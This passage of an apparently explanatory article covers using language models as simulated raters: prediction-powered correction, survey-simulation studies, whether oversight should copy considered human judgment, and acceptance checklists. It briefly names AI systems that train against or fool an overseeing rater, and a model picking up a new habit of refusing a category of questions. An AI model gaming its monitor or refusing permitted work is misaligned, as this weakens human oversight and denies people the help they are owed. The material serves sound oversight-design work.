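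The corrected average can also be more precise than the human average alone. With many simulated ratings, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between human and simulated ratings. If the simulated ratings have the right scale and explain a share R² of the variance in the human ratings, n human ratings become worth

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.36, the 200 ratings give about the same precision as 312 ratings. R² cannot exceed the reliability of the human ratings, so if single ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the effective sample size can grow by at most two thirds.

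*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, November 2026) applied the method to simulated survey answers. The study predicted 83 opinions and health outcomes from demographics, then combined predictions for more than 3 million people in census data with real answers from two American surveys. The best language models increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by only about 3%, equivalent to adding about 100 respondents to the General Social Survey's 3,544. Conventional models trained on human answers increased it by 7% to 12%.

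Language models may be more useful for new questions. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 human answers. The gains could be larger for simulated raters of AI outputs than for these simulated respondents, because the raters see the answer they have to judge and not just a few demographic facts.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) likewise finds that even a small number of human answers can reduce the bias of a simulation. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to divide the human sample among several questions. In general, more people should answer the questions on which the differences between human and simulated answers vary most, because a constant difference takes few people to measure, even if it is large.

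For this method, people must rate a representative sample of the items, and the developer should not tune the simulated rater on those same ratings. To compare two AI systems, people must rate a sample from each, because the simulated rater may favour one system's style. The correction is unreliable when samples are very small.

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but not the individual labels. It is therefore well suited to evaluations, but it does not fix preference data, because the reward model learns from each label. It also does not help in oversight when someone has to decide whether to allow a particular action.

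### Should oversight copy human judgment?

Someone who oversees an AI system should arguably aim to reproduce the verdicts people would reach with enough time, evidence and discussion, rather than their first answers. A tired reviewer may miss a security flaw or approve a confident but false explanation, and a perfect simulation of that reviewer would do the same.

The studies above give this objection some support. The experts who reviewed website suggestions nearly doubled their agreement by debating them, and the political scientists more than doubled theirs by clarifying the rules. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence, since people and models tend to disagree about the same ambiguous texts. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the best possible alt-test score goes to a model that always predicts the majority's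 label, so being right when the majority is wrong lowers a model's score.

A low match with people is as consistent with bad judgment as with better judgment. If developers excuse a model's departures from human answers as improvements, they can no longer use its agreement with people as evidence for it and need another reason to trust it. For factual questions, they can check the model's answers against the facts. For questions of harm or acceptable risk, they can test whether people come to agree with the model after careful thought.

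Suppose a model and ordinary reviewers disagree on 100 cases. New reviewers get more time and the relevant evidence, and see both verdicts without knowing which came from the model. If they side with the model in 70 cases, the 95% interval is about 60% to 78%, which is good evidence that the model's verdict is usually better when the two disagree. The new reviewers should not see the model's own arguments, since fluent writing might persuade them of a wrong verdict. They should also review some cases on which the model and the first reviewers agreed, to find errors that both made.

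A simulated rater can have a good average score and still miss rare, seriously harmful outputs. If one output in 100 is seriously harmful, a random test of 100 outputs will contain about one, which is too few to estimate how often the rater misses them. Developers therefore need a separate test set of known serious cases. If the rater catches all the cases in a set of 300, its true miss rate on cases of that kind is probably below 1%.

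Simulated raters are easiest to justify in oversight as an additional alarm. Flagging a harmless action takes a few minutes of a person's time, but a harmful action goes ahead if the rater clears it and nobody else looks. So it makes sense to use the rater to send more cases to human review well before using it to exempt cases from review.

### Acceptance checklist

The numbers below are starting points, and developers should tighten them where errors cost more.

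For preference data, accept the simulated rater if:

- At least three people have labelled each of 100 or more random pairs, and their agreement is at least 0.2.
- The rater passes the AltRA-Test on pairs that played no part in choosing the model or prompt.
- The rater also passes on each important kind of question, with enough labels for a separate test.
- Its probabilities match how often people choose each answer, including on close pairs.
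- Between answers of equal quality, it shows no strong preference for length, flattery or a particular model's style.
- A small model trained on its labels develops no new habit, such as refusing one category of question, that a model trained on human labels lacks.

For scoring AI outputs in evaluations, accept it if:

- The developer has decided whether the evaluation needs a ranking, a change over time or an absolute score, and has tested the rater for that purpose.
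- People have rated a random sample of outputs from every system in the comparison.
- The published averages include the prediction-powered correction, with an interval that reflects the size of the human sample.
- The systems did not train against the same rater or a close relative of it.
- People rate a new sample whenever the rater changes or the systems start to produce a different kind of output.

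For oversight, accept it if:

- The human comparison includes verdicts that people reached with time, evidence and discussion, as well as their first answers.
- In a blind review of disagreements, people side with the rater significantly more than half the time.
- The rater catches all of at least 300 known serious cases, including some that testers designed to fool it.
- The AI system under oversight has not trained against the rater.
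- People decide every flagged case and regularly check a random sample of the cases that the rater cleared.
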